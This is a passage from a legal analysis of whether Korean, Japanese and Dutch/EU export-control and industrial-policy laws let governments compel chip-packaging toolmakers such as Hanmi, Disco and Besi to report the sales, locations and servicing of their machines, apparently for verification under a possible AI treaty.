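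The other difficulty is that the ministry may not be able to compel a company to comply. The translation of Article 9 uses the word "request", and the article itself contains no penalty for a company that declines. The Korean wording may be firmer than the English. The Korean title of the matching article in the decree uses *yogu*, which can also mean "demand", while a later article on the origin of goods uses the milder *yocheong*, and the translators render both as "request". Even so, the ministry could not fine anyone without a penalty clause that covers Article 9, and it is not confirmed that the current Act has one.

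The Act readily lets a minister request data. Article 7(4), for example, allows requests to Korean companies that do business abroad, again whether or not their products are listed. The purpose is to plan the promotion of Korean commerce, which is far removed from arms-control verification, and the article likewise contains no penalty.

The second hook, Article 5(4), lets the minister limit or ban exports when this is necessary to perform duties under trade treaties to maintain international peace and security. The minister can act fairly fast, because the decree does not require a prior investigation for treaty duties. It does require one for several other grounds in Article 5, and that investigation may last up to a year. An AI treaty would again have to count as a treaty on trade. Under Article 3, the government must also keep treaty-based trade restrictions to the minimum necessary.

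If Korea used Article 5(4) to require a permit for every bonder export, the toolmakers would become permit holders subject to Article 48. But this depends on the kind of permission the ministry creates. The Act uses "export permission" as a defined term for strategic items and "approval" for other restricted goods. A toolmaker with a different kind of clearance could argue that it isn't a permit holder under Article 48. The ministry would be safer if it also put bonders on the strategic list under Article 19.

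Article 11 may fit an AI treaty better than either hook, because it does not require the treaty to concern trade. The minister can designate goods by public notice, require approval for each export, and limit quantities and destinations. An approval normally lasts one year. The exporter needs a new approval to change important details and must report minor changes. Korea could use these powers to learn about future bonder sales without a new statute, but Article 48 may still not apply to an approval.

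None of these restrictions applies to a bonder that left Korea three years ago. Article 9 is the only treaty provision that could support a direct question about machines already in customers' plants, but it is the one without its own penalty.

### The strategic-industry laws

Korea also has statutes for industries it considers vital, where the trade ministry could look for a wider power. Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026) notes that approval and reporting systems for important technologies run alongside the Foreign Trade Act. Since their lists cover know-how, these systems may give no power to ask about machines.

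The National High-Tech Strategic Industries Act supports and protects selected industries. The list of its articles from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024), as of 31 December 2024, includes four that matter here:

- Article 7 provides for surveys of the current state of strategic industries.
- Article 10 deals with adjustments to stabilise supply in an emergency.
- Article 45 covers the submission of data and inspections.
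- Article 51 sets administrative fines.

These titles show that the Act has an inspection power, but not whom officials can question or whether refusing leads to a fine. Article 45 is among the supplementary provisions, so it probably helps the ministry enforce the rest of the Act. It probably applies to companies that hold designated technology and those that receive support under the Act. Hanmi might be one of them, but even then it is doubtful whether officials could ask it about a customer's plant in Taiwan.

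An Article 7 survey might include more companies. The ministry could reasonably ask toolmakers how many bonders they make and export, since a survey of the chip industry would be incomplete without its equipment. Asking for each bonder's serial number and present location would go well beyond what such a survey needs. Article 10 could justify questions about stocks and production during a shortage, for example if Korean memory makers could not get enough bonders. Both articles are meant for managing Korean industry, so a treaty census would need a different justification.

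The Industrial Technology Protection Act uses another list, of "national core technologies". Companies used to apply to the minister for a decision on whether their technology belonged on it. According to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*, amendments now let the minister start this process and require anyone who comes to hold a core technology to register. The state can therefore compel a company to identify itself as a holder. If the list included bonding technology, the ministry could learn from the register which companies have it, but not which foreign plants have the machines.

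Whether bonder technology is designated under either statute is unconfirmed. Designation would matter most for service visits. The strategic-industries Act requires approval to export designated technology, and training a foreign customer during a visit might need that approval if the engineers taught any of it. An ordinary sale of a finished bonder probably would not, because a customer can use the machine without learning how to build it.

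Korea's supply-chain stabilisation law, in force since June 2024, seems the least promising. It aims to protect the supply of goods and materials on which the Korean economy depends. The government might use it to ask Hanmi about imported parts or about bonders that Korean chipmakers need, but it is hard to see how knowing the location of a bonder in another country would serve that aim. The Korean text would need checking for the exact scope of the law's information powers and for whether it names bonders or their parts.

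### The sample order for Hanmi and Hanwha

Suppose Hanmi sold the four bonders in the sample case. The table shows what the trade ministry could probably do today, if Article 48 still reads as it did in 2016.

| Demand | Bonders listed | Bonders unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and delivery site | Read the licence file; order a report under Article 48 | Consult customs records; ask Hanmi |
| Present location of each machine | Order a report if the minister notifies this as a further matter | Ask Hanmi |
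| Service dates and work done | Same as for location, but with a weaker legal argument | Ask Hanmi; look for parts shipments in customs records |

No entry for bonders turned up in the recent additions to Korea's list, so the right-hand column more likely applies. In that case, the ministry would know roughly what left the country but would have no clear power to find out what happened to it afterward. Hanmi could refuse the second and third demands without risking even the small fine.

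The ministry could demand a report and inspect the books if it suspected that Hanmi should have had a permit, because the second group under Article 48 includes companies that exported controlled goods without one. But it would need a reason to think that these bonders were controlled, and it couldn't use that suspicion to ask about every machine Hanmi ever sold.

Article 48 leaves a further gap when Hanwha Semitech supplies its customer SK hynix in Korea. Hanwha exports nothing when it delivers a bonder to a Korean plant, so Article 48 does not apply even if the machine is listed. If SK hynix later moved the bonder to a plant abroad, SK hynix would be the exporter, and the ministry would have to question it instead of Hanwha. Hanwha might know the new address because its engineers reinstalled the machine, but it would still not be a permit holder.

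The ministry could improve its position without parliament by listing bonders. Under Article 19, the minister designates strategic items by public notice, after consulting other agencies and in line with the international export-control regimes. BKL describes the 2026 changes as following those regimes and "comparable multilateral cooperation", which suggests that Korea does not always wait for every member of a regime to agree. Each new foreign sale would then create a licence file and a permit holder, and the ministry could try to attach reporting conditions. The toolmakers would still have no clear duty to answer questions about bonders that Hanmi had already exported lawfully without a permit, or about those that Hanwha sold inside Korea.

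## Japan: the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and the economic security law

Japan's trade ministry, METI, is better placed than Korea's to ask about machines that are not on the control list. Article 55-8 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets METI demand reports from companies that hold no export licence, and since December 2024 METI has used the article to make companies report technology transfers that need no licence. METI could probably order Disco to report on unlisted grinders, but it would have to show that the information serves the Act's purpose, and the fine for refusing is small.

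This section uses the English translation of the *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949) from Japanese Law Translation, a database run by Japan's Ministry of Justice. The translation includes amendments up to Act No. 97 of 2022, and only the Japanese text has legal force. Japan's parliament, the Diet, amended the Act again on 29 May 2026. The Ministry of Finance says this amendment concerns the screening of foreign investment in Japan, so it probably leaves the articles on exports and reports unchanged. Anyone drafting an order would need to check those articles in the current Japanese text.

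### Licences for goods and technology

Article 47 permits exports with the minimum of restrictions. Article 48 then gives METI's minister three powers to restrict them:

- Under paragraph 1, exporters need a licence to send specified goods to specified regions, where a cabinet order identifies the export as a threat to international peace and security.
- Under paragraph 2, the minister may require a licence for the same goods when they go elsewhere, to make the first rule effective.
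- Under paragraph 3, the minister may require "approval" for a kind of goods or a destination on several further grounds.

One ground for a control under paragraph 3 is that Japan needs it to perform a treaty "or other international agreement". Unlike Article 5(4) of the Korean Act, paragraph 3 does not require the treaty to concern trade. Japan might not need a binding treaty, because another ground is contributing to international efforts towards peace. If several governments agreed informally to track packaging tools, METI could try to use that ground to require approval for each grinder exported.

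Under Article 25, a company based in Japan may need a licence to provide a foreign customer with technology for designing, manufacturing or using specified goods. As in Korea, teaching a customer's staff to run a listed machine may count as providing technology, but a repair that passes on no know-how does not.

Article 25(6) could bring even that repair under control. It lets the minister require permission for "service transactions" between residents of Japan and non-residents if leaving them unrestricted would prevent Japan from performing an international agreement or contributing to efforts towards peace. The Act defines service transactions as supplying labour or a benefit, so under an AI treaty METI could make Disco apply for permission before its engineers visited a foreign plant. Article 25(4), which deals with sales in which goods move between two foreign countries, might apply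 if Disco bought back a used grinder in one foreign country and resold it in another.

The Act leaves cabinet orders to specify the goods, technologies and destinations. Under Article 67, the minister may attach conditions to a licence, provided they are the minimum necessary. A condition could require Disco to report if it learns that a customer has moved a machine.

### Article 55-8: the power to demand reports

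Article 55-8 applies to a person who "is undertaking or has undertaken" a transaction, an action or a payment "to which this Act applies", and to "any related person". The minister may ask them for the substance of the transaction and any other information related to it.

This covers more people than Article 48 of the Korean Act, because it applies to companies in Japan even if they don't hold a licence. Article 6 of the Japanese Act, which defines its terms, does not define "related person", but the phrase would naturally include a dealer or freight company that handled a machine.

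Article 71 makes it a crime to ignore an order based on Article 55-8 or to report falsely, so reporting is mandatory even though the English text says the minister "may ask" for a report. Article 9 of the Korean Act has no such penalty.

The minister can use the power only "to the extent necessary for achieving the purpose of this Act". Article 1 defines that purpose as the normal development of international transactions and the maintenance of peace and security in Japan and the international community, through the minimum necessary controls. A count of machines that make AI hardware could plausibly serve international security, but it would be harder to show that METI needed each item of information.

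The Act leaves the reporting procedure to lower rules. Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan Adds Permanent Magnets, Perovskite Solar Cells and Six More Items*, traces the steps for technology transfers. Article 18-8 of the Foreign Exchange Order, a cabinet order, lets METI specify what it wants reported by notifying the people concerned or by another method set by ministerial ordinance. The ordinance allows either an individual or a published notice, and the recipient must then report without delay. Hamamoto's company sells export-control software, but he cites the official text for each step. The ordinance covers technology and services, so an official seeking shipment records would need to find the matching rule for goods.

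### Whether the power covers unlisted tools

The answer depends on the words "to which this Act applies". Disco could argue that the Act applies to an export only if the export needs a licence or approval. Any wider reading would cover almost every cross-border sale, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's principle of minimum controls. If that argument succeeded, METI could question Disco only about listed machines and would have little more power than the Korean ministry.

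METI could cite several provisions of the Act in reply. Article 47 governs exports in general, and Article 51 lets the minister suspend shipments of any designated item for up to a month in an emergency. Article 55 requires people to report payments between Japan and foreign countries, whatever their purpose, subject to exceptions in a cabinet order. The Act therefore seems to apply at least to a foreign chipmaker's payment to Disco for an unlisted grinder, and Article 55-8 extends to related information. The finance minister may be the competent minister for payments, in which case METI would need the finance ministry's cooperation.

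METI can also point to catch-all control, under which any sale of an unlisted grinder could turn out to need a licence. *Japan export control update* (Nakajima, Sakurada and colleagues, 2024) describes a METI advisory panel's proposal to make exporters check for military uses and users without waiting for a warning from the ministry. The panel wanted to limit this duty to sensitive items whose use the exporter can verify. One of its examples was equipment that the exporter has to install and maintain on site, which includes many packaging tools.

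METI's practice is stronger evidence than any of these arguments. Under the prior notification system, described below, METI uses Article 55-8 to demand reports on technology that falls only under the catch-all rules. In METI's view, then, the Act can apply to a transaction that needs no licence. A court could disagree, but Disco would have to challenge a reading that the ministry has followed since 2024.

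On this reading, the main limit is necessity. If METI suspected that a plant was making processors for missiles, it could easily justify asking who owns the plant's grinders and where they are, because the answers would help it decide whether future exports need a licence. METI would have a much weaker case for demanding a list of every grinder Disco has ever sold, including those at well-known memory plants. A treaty that required such a list would give METI the justification it lacks, since the Act already treats performing international agreements as a ground for controlling goods and services.

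### Inspections and penalties

Article 68 lets officials enter the office, factory or other premises of a person who has carried out a transaction under the Act, or of a relevant person. They may examine books, documents and other objects, and question people. At Disco they could look for service reports and the installed-base record, if the company keeps these in Japan.

Under a differently worded limit, inspections must be necessary "for bringing this Act into effect", and officials may not use them for criminal investigations. METI could probably inspect Disco's records to check a report that it had lawfully ordered. It would find it harder to justify an inspection meant only to gather useful information about foreign chip plants.

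The penalties vary a great deal with the legal route METI chooses.

| Breach | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a reporting order, or reporting falsely | Six months in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen | 500,000 yen |
| Obstructing an inspection, or refusing to answer questions | Six months in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen | 500,000 yen |
| Breaking a condition of a licence under Article 48(1) | Three years in prison, a fine of 1 million yen, or both | 1 million yen |
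| Breaking a condition of an approval under Article 48(3) | Civil fine of 100,000 yen | 100,000 yen |
| Exporting without a licence under Article 48(1) | Seven years in prison, a fine of 20 million yen, or both | 700 million yen |

A fine of 500,000 yen, a few thousand dollars, would have little effect on a large toolmaker. The possible prison term may matter more because it falls on the people who withhold or falsify the report.

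A reporting condition in a security licence would put more pressure on the company, because the court may fine it up to three times the value of the goods if that exceeds 1 million yen. A company that promised to report a machine's relocation and failed to do so might therefore be fined up to three times the machine's price, assuming the court treated the machine as the subject of the breach. The same condition in a treaty-based approval under Article 48(3) would carry only a civil fine of 100,000 yen. If Japan wanted to implement an AI treaty through approvals, its officials would have to take this difference in penalties into account.

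Article 53 allows a more serious sanction, a ban of up to a year on importing or exporting. The minister may impose it on a person who has violated the Act, or an order under it, "with regard to the import or export of goods". Failing to answer questions about an export might count as such a violation. METI would be unlikely to stop all of Disco's exports over a late report, and doing so would hurt chipmakers around the world, but the company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility.

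### The prior notification system

Nakajima and colleagues describe a report by a panel that saw a weakness in licensing. Whether an unlisted technology needs a licence depends on its intended use at the time of the deal, but a customer with civilian plans may later turn to military work. Because technology is harder to control than goods once it has left the country, the panel proposed in April 2024 that companies report certain transfers before signing a contract. It suggested Article 55-8 as a legal basis.

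METI published draft rules on 6 September 2024, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2024). Baker McKenzie's *Japan introduces advance reporting requirement for transfers of technologies* (2024) dates the final rules to 30 October and their entry into force to 30 December. METI amended a ministerial ordinance and issued a notice under Article 55-8 that names the technologies and the kinds of transaction (CISTEC, 2025), so it needed no new Act.

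A company goes through the following steps.

1. It checks whether the notice names its technology. The notice covers only technology that is subject to catch-all control, and only technology for designing or manufacturing the named products. Listed technology goes through ordinary licensing. The system began with ten fields: multilayer ceramic capacitors, acoustic wave filters, electrolytic copper foil, dielectric films, barium titanate powder, carbon fibres, silicon carbide fibres, photoresists, metal target materials and electron microscopes.
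2. It checks the transfer. METI limits the duty for now to transfers that enable someone to manufacture or develop products abroad, such as moving production to a local subsidiary or hiring a foreign contract manufacturer. A licence to use a technology falls outside the duty if no direct technical instruction comes with it.
3. It checks the destination. Hamamoto lists 27 exempt countries, including the United States, South Korea, the Netherlands and Austria. Taiwan and Singapore are not exempt.
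4. It sends METI a one-page report before it signs the contract. The report describes the technology, the transaction's purpose and its background.
5. It discusses the risks with METI. The ministry may share information about a suspicious customer, suggest changes to the contract or offer support.
6. METI decides whether to require a licence application, normally within 30 days of the report. It may do this if its concerns remain, or if the discussion shows that licence conditions would help.

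If a company forgets to report, METI first gives guidance and may then order it to improve. Penalties can follow if the company disobeys or the case is serious.

The METI notice also exempts some transfers, such as those solely for inspection, testing or quality assurance where the risk is clearly small. Hamamoto, citing the ministry's published answers, reports that technology for using a product is excluded too. This exclusion matters more for service visits, because an engineer who shows a customer how to operate or maintain a machine would normally be providing that kind of technology.

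The system is useful evidence for a packaging-tool register because it is a standing duty to report transfers that need no licence. METI also interpreted the Act broadly. Its notice applies to companies that intend to make a transfer, while Article 55-8, in translation, covers people who are making or have made one. Asking about completed sales of grinders would fit that wording more easily.

METI was otherwise cautious. It left out goods and chose technologies that could help a foreign military if the recipient failed to protect them. The notification duty doesn't apply to transfers that companies completed before it covered their technology. A register of machines would have to cover goods and past sales, so METI could cite the notification system as a precedent for the register's method but not its scope.

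METI has expanded the list several times. In June 2025 it added technologies for magnetic sensors, titanium sponge and battery materials, and in January 2026 it added quantum dots, display materials and the insertion tubes of certain endoscopes. That brought the total to 19 by METI's count. Eight more additions were due to take effect on 16 August 2026, according to Hamamoto, who compared the old and new texts shortly before that date. They include permanent magnets, perovskite solar cells, gallium nitride substrates and two kinds of solder resist (an insulating coating).

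None of these entries covers bonding, thinning or cutting chips. The closest concerns the liquid solder resist used in semiconductor manufacturing, which is a material rather than a machine. Another August entry covers technology for laser machines that process perovskite solar cells, so METI is willing to name production equipment.

If METI added wafer grinders in the same way, Disco would have to report before moving grinder production to a factory in Taiwan. It would still not have to report selling a finished grinder there or sending an engineer to repair one. To cover those goods and services, METI would need a separate notice based on the same article.

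### The Economic Security Promotion Act

Japan's other main statute in this field, the Economic Security Promotion Act, aims to keep essential products available in Japan. The government designates critical products, and their suppliers can then receive support (Ministry of Finance, *Addition to the Core Business Sectors of the FEFTA*, 2023). Semiconductors are among 12 designated product groups, according to Asia Business Daily's *Measures to Maintain International Competitiveness in Advanced Industries*.

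It is unconfirmed whether the semiconductor designation includes the machines that make and package chips. The current rules on surveying suppliers are also unconfirmed, including whether a company has to answer and whether the Diet changed them in 2025 or 2026. An official would need to check these points in the Japanese text before sending Disco a questionnaire.

Even a compulsory survey would probably be a poor tool for a verifier. A ministry could reasonably ask Disco how many grinders it can build, which imported parts it depends on and how long Japanese chipmakers wait for a machine. The survey might yield production totals, which a verifier could compare with shipment records. But the ministry could rarely justify asking about individual customers abroad, because the location of a grinder in a foreign plant has little to do with whether Japan has enough chips.

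Subsidies may be more useful. Asia Business Daily reports that METI planned new conditions on subsidies in five sectors, including semiconductors. Recipients would have to tell METI which important technologies they need to protect, and take steps to stop key staff from taking technology abroad when they retire. METI could perhaps also require subsidized toolmakers to report where their machines are, but a profitable toolmaker could avoid this by declining the subsidy.

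Designation also affects foreign investors. The Ministry of Finance added business sectors related to the critical products to the list of sectors in which foreigners must notify the government before investing. These notifications can show who wants to buy into a Japanese company, but investors file them, and they contain nothing about the company's machines in customers' plants.

### The sample order for Disco

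If Disco sold four unlisted grinders to the plant in the sample case, METI would probably base the whole order on Article 55-8, but its position would be stronger for some demands than for others.

To trace Disco's shipments, METI could begin with customs records. Article 54 puts the heads of Japan's customs offices under the METI minister's direction for imports and exports, so the ministry should be able to see what Disco declared. METI could then order Disco to supply any missing details, such as where it delivered the machines if the invoice names only a contractor. The buyer and the delivery site are part of the substance of the sale, and Disco would have little ground for refusing once METI had shown that it needed the information.

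**Installed machines.** Each grinder's present location is not part of the original sale, so METI would have to call it "other information related to the transaction". That description is reasonable if Disco still services the machines under the sales contract, and weaker if the warranty ended years ago. As in Korea, the ministry could argue that a new location may mean a new user, which matters here for catch-all control of spare parts and later sales.

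Article 55-8 gives METI a right to information but does not clearly oblige a company to investigate. If Disco had lost track of the fourth machine, it could probably answer that it did not know where it was. METI might ask Disco to contact the customer, but the article's wording gives weak support for punishing a refusal.

If Disco sells a grinder to a memory plant in Japan, it exports nothing, and the Act probably does not cover a sale between two residents. But if the plant later ships the grinder abroad, METI can question the plant as the exporter and may be able to question Disco as a related person. The Korean ministry could not question Hanwha on that basis.

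**Service visits.** Under Article 5, the Act also applies to work that a Japan-based company's employees and agents do abroad in connection with its business, so a Disco engineer who recalibrates a grinder in a foreign plant falls within its territorial scope. METI could treat the visit as a service transaction with a non-resident, or as information related to the original sale, and order Disco to report the date and the work done. That order would seem to have a weaker legal basis if a foreign subsidiary employed the engineer and billed the customer, but METI could still ask the parent for any visit reports it holds in Japan.

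Unless a treaty was in force, Disco's best defence to all three demands would be that METI did not need the answers. That defence would be fairly weak if METI asked about four grinders at one suspicious plant, and strong if it asked for a worldwide census.

METI might also be unable to pass the answers on. Article 69-4 lets the government give information to foreign authorities only for screening foreign investment, and only if the other country protects confidential information as well as Japan does. The Act contains no similar permission for export reports. Since the Diet thought it necessary to write detailed conditions for sharing investment data, METI's authority to send Disco's customer list to a treaty body without such a provision would be uncertain.

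## The Netherlands: European Union export rules and Dutch national powers

Dutch officials have a firmer basis for asking Besi about unlisted bonders than Korean officials have for asking Hanmi. A European Union regulation requires exporters of dual-use items to keep records for five years and produce them on request, and its definition of dual-use items does not depend on the control list. These records would show where Besi shipped its machines and give some information about service work. They might not show where a machine is today. To find that out, Dutch officials would need to use national inspection powers, whose reach is less certain.

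Regulation 2021/821 applies directly in the Netherlands and Austria, so companies must follow it even without a national act. The wording here comes from Respectus' *EU* (2024), an unofficial copy of the regulation dated November 2024. The EU has changed the control list since then, and anyone drafting an order would need to check the articles in the official text.

### Whether an unlisted bonder is a dual-use item

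An item can be dual-use without being listed in Annex I, the EU's control list. Article 2(1) defines dual-use items by whether they have "both civil and military" uses. The definition extends to software and technology, and it doesn't mention Annex I. Article 3 requires a licence for dual-use items "listed in Annex I" and adds that other articles may require one for certain dual-use items "not listed in Annex I". A notice on national measures in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) also refers to "non-listed dual-use items".

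The record-keeping rules support the same reading. Article 27(1) applies to exporters of "dual-use items", while Article 27(4), on shipments between member states, applies only to dual-use items "listed in Annex I". The drafters evidently added those words when they wanted the narrower meaning.

The definition depends on what an item can be used for, and a bonder that stacks memory for a data centre could also stack memory for a missile's computer. Article 4 also counts the use of production equipment to make military items as a "military end-use". Besi might argue that a bonder has no military use because it only joins chips, but these rules make that argument weak.

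Besi's better argument is that the definition, read broadly, would also cover lorries, laptops and ordinary machine tools, since they have military uses too. A court might hesitate to punish a company that never suspected its product was dual-use. But Besi would struggle to claim this, because the Dutch government already requires licences for other chipmaking machines on security grounds. The broad reading fits the text better, although only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

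### Five years of records

Article 27(1) requires exporters to keep invoices, transport papers and similar documents. Together these must show:

- what the items were and how many the exporter shipped;
- the name and address of the exporter and of the consignee;
- the end use and end user, where known.

Companies must keep the records for at least five years from the end of the calendar year of the export, and produce them if the competent authority asks. If Besi exported a bonder in March 2022, it must keep the records until the end of 2027. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*, also gives five years. Unlike the Korean record-keeping duty, the EU duty probably covers an ordinary sale of an unlisted bonder.

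The regulation also requires records of technical assistance, which under Article 2(9) includes advice by telephone. Article 27(2) requires a provider to be able to prove which items it worked on, over what period, where the items and services went, and which countries were involved. The record need not give the plant's address or describe the repair. A verifier would usually learn more from the engineers' visit reports than from the records the law requires.

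Whether a company counts as a provider depends partly on where it is established. Under Article 2(10), a provider is someone who gives assistance from the EU into another country, or who is resident or established in a member state and gives it abroad. Besi's Dutch company is therefore a provider if it sends an engineer to a plant in Taiwan, but a subsidiary established in Singapore would normally not be one if it sent its own staff there.

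A similar problem arises if Besi builds a bonder at a factory in Asia and ships it from there, because nothing leaves the EU and there is no EU exporter. The brokering rules may fill part of this gap. Under Article 2(7), selling goods located in one non-EU country for transfer to another is a brokering service, and Article 27(2) requires brokers to keep records too. If Besi's Dutch company sold a bonder from a Malaysian factory to a Taiwanese plant, it would probably have to keep a record as a broker. If an Asian subsidiary made the sale on its own account, the regulation would probably require no record.

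The EU export regulation also leaves a gap for sales inside the EU, where its record-keeping duty covers only listed items. This could matter more in future, because the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal for a new semiconductor law, envisages a plant in the EU that would combine leading-edge chipmaking with advanced 3D packaging. Pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. If Besi supplied unlisted bonders to that plant, the export regulation would not require it to record the delivery.

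### The power to ask about any transaction

Article 28 requires each member state to let its authorities gather information on "any order or transaction involving dual-use items". If an unlisted bonder is a dual-use item, the power covers a sale that needed no licence and an order that Besi has not yet shipped. Japan's Article 55-8 could be as broad, but METI would first have to show that its Act applies to the sale.

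Article 28 binds states rather than companies, so Besi would not have to answer a letter that cited only this article. The Netherlands has to use its own law to create the power to demand an answer. The regulation also leaves each state to set penalties, which Article 25 requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

The power is also limited to ensuring that the regulation "is properly applied". As in Japan, questions about one suspicious plant would fit that purpose much better than a worldwide count of bonders for a treaty body. The ministry could reply that it needed the count to decide whether to put bonders on a national control list, and Article 23 does expect states to share the analysis behind planned additions to such lists. That would be a reasonable ground for a single survey, but a weak one for a new report every quarter.

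Article 28 also mentions a power to enter premises, but its wording is narrower for service companies than for exporters. The power covers the premises of anyone with an interest in an export transaction, but it covers those of technical assistance providers only in the circumstances set out in Article 8, which concern weapons and military uses. The article gives these powers as examples, so a member state can go further in its own law.

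### Licences for unlisted machines and for service

The EU's catch-all control, in Article 4, is broader than Korea's but depends on narrower conditions than a general concern about military use. The authority can require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may be intended for one of these uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
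- a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military items that someone exported from a member state without permission.

An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

The second use is the most relevant to Besi. If a plant in an embargoed country made processors for military equipment, Dutch officials could require a licence for the plant's next bonder. The rule covers only embargoes imposed by certain formal decisions of the EU, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. A plant that made chips only for civilian data centres would not be covered.

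Article 9 gives a member state more freedom by letting it ban or license exports of unlisted dual-use items "for reasons of public security", including the prevention of terrorism, or for human rights reasons. The state must tell the Commission and the other member states its exact reasons, and the Commission publishes the measure. Under Article 10, another member state can then require licences for the same items if it informs the exporter of a public-security or human-rights concern. If the Netherlands listed hybrid bonders, that could help Austria control exports of similar Austrian-made machines.

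Service work rarely needs its own licence. Under Article 8, a company needs one for technical assistance on a listed item if the authority has told it that the item may be intended for a use in Article 4. If the company itself knows of such a use, it must notify the authority. Member states may extend the licensing requirement to unlisted items. The article exempts assistance to certain countries and the minimum work needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a machine that the state has already licensed.

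When a service licence is necessary, Article 13 requires it to identify the end user and its exact location. The application must also describe the items and their quantity, so the two documents contain what a verifier would want. A government that extended Article 8 to bonders at a suspect plant could therefore learn about each planned service contract before the engineers travelled, although routine work at ordinary plants would still need no licence.

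### Information requests under the EU Chips Act

The EU also has a law on chip supply, the Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023. The Netherlands later made its Minister of Economic Affairs the competent authority under the act, according to a notice in the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2024).

The Act gives officials little power over Besi in normal times. Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem* reports that the Commission thinks the existing tools depend heavily on voluntary information outside a crisis. The exact terms of the 2023 Act's crisis powers would need checking before anyone relied on them.

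In June 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Act. The new version would let it gather information in three stages.

1. **Routine monitoring.** Under Articles 33 and 35, the Commission could ask companies for information, and they could refuse. Member states could ask "key market actors", which they would identify partly by their share of the EU or world market. Besi might qualify because of its position in hybrid bonding.
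2. **Warning of a disruption.** If the Commission learned of a risk of serious disruption to chip supplies, it would call a special meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, which brings together the member states. After consulting the board, it could send individual companies a request under Article 38. Their representatives would have to supply the information, and the company could face a penalty for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
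3. **Crisis.** Under Article 39, the Council of the EU could declare a crisis if shortages seriously harmed critical sectors. It would act by qualified majority, for up to 12 months at first, and the Commission could then use emergency measures.

The second stage would be the main change. The preferred option in a European Commission impact-assessment text includes information requests outside a crisis. A request could go to any company in the chip supply chain that provides services in the EU or offers products on the EU market. Those companies might include Hanmi or Disco, though the Commission would find it harder to enforce a request against a company outside Europe.

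Besi could quite easily avoid these individual requests by joining an online platform that the proposal would create for companies to pool supply-chain data. The Commission would send its request to the platform, and member companies would not have to answer it themselves. Because the platform is designed to produce aggregated information, the Commission might learn how many bonders the industry needs without learning which customer has them.

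For a verifier, the requests would also have the same weakness as the Korean and Japanese supply laws. The Commission could ask only for information it needs to assess a supply risk, which would rarely include the location of a bonder in Taiwan.

The proposal is not yet law. It went to the European Parliament's industry committee, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). An automated tracker, BILL's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), still showed it at first reading in November 2026.

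### Dutch export-control law and inspections

Dutch law adds the offices, national licences and inspection powers that the EU regulation leaves to member states. The strategic goods decree, issued under the General Customs Act, is the main instrument for goods. Article 4 of the decree lets the minister responsible for foreign trade use Article 9 of the EU regulation to ban exports of unlisted dual-use items or require a licence for them, according to the explanatory note in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). The customs service carries out the decree.

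The minister used this power in June 2023 to issue the regulation on advanced chip equipment. Since 1 September 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send designated machines outside the EU (Baker McKenzie, 2023). They apply to Dutch Customs, but the minister remains responsible for the licences. The Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) takes its definition of "exporter" from the EU regulation, so it would not normally cover a foreign subsidiary selling from a foreign factory.

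The Strategic Services Act covers matters that a customs rule for goods may not, such as software, know-how and technical services. In January 2025 the minister added a clause basing the chip-equipment regulation on Article 2(5) of this Act as well as on the decree, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). The change probably gave the controls on software and technology a firmer legal basis. It doesn't show that officials can use the Act to question a company about unlisted machines, which would need to be checked in the Act's text.

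The General Administrative Law Act is more promising because its inspection powers do not depend on a control list. In general, it lets officials who supervise compliance with a law demand information, examine business records and enter premises other than homes. People must give the officials whatever cooperation they reasonably need. An official would have to check the current wording, the penalty for refusing and any special rules in the General Customs Act before ordering Besi to answer.

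These general powers still depend on the law that the official supervises. A customs officer could use them to check whether Besi keeps the records that Article 27 requires or has missed a licence requirement, but not to carry out a treaty that no Dutch statute had yet turned into duties for companies. Article 28 has much the same limit, but the limit matters less when officials ask for records that the company must keep anyway.

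### What licensing already requires of ASML

The experience of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, is the best indication of what licensing could require of Besi. The Dutch government widened its chip-equipment controls in September 2024. According to its *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), officials assess each application individually and the measure is not an export ban. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that ASML said it would have to apply to the Dutch government for export licences, but saw this mainly as an administrative change that would not affect its revenue.

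Dutch licensing also affects machines that ASML has already installed. The annex in force since 15 November 2025 covers specially designed parts and accessories for the listed production machines. It also covers software designed for the "use" of a listed scanner, the machine that projects a chip's pattern onto the wafer, and technology needed for that use. Under the EU regulation's definitions, which the annex follows, "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair. ASML may therefore need a licence to send a spare part, load service software or pass on repair instructions.

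The annex also covers upgrades. One entry lists equipment designed to increase the number of wafers that certain scanners process per hour by at least 1 per cent. An upgrade kit for a scanner installed years ago can therefore need its own licence, which gives the ministry information about some machines long after their original sale.

A service visit does not always require a licence. An engineer who cleans or realigns a scanner without supplying listed parts, software or technology provides only technical assistance, which falls under the narrower rules in Article 8. But a major repair would often involve something that needs a licence. The licence file could then show the customer and the item, but perhaps not the date the engineer arrived.

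The Dutch regulation's licensing requirements do not cover Besi's bonders, because the annex has no entry for bonding or packaging and its service controls refer back to listed machines. The EU's Annex I would need a separate check.

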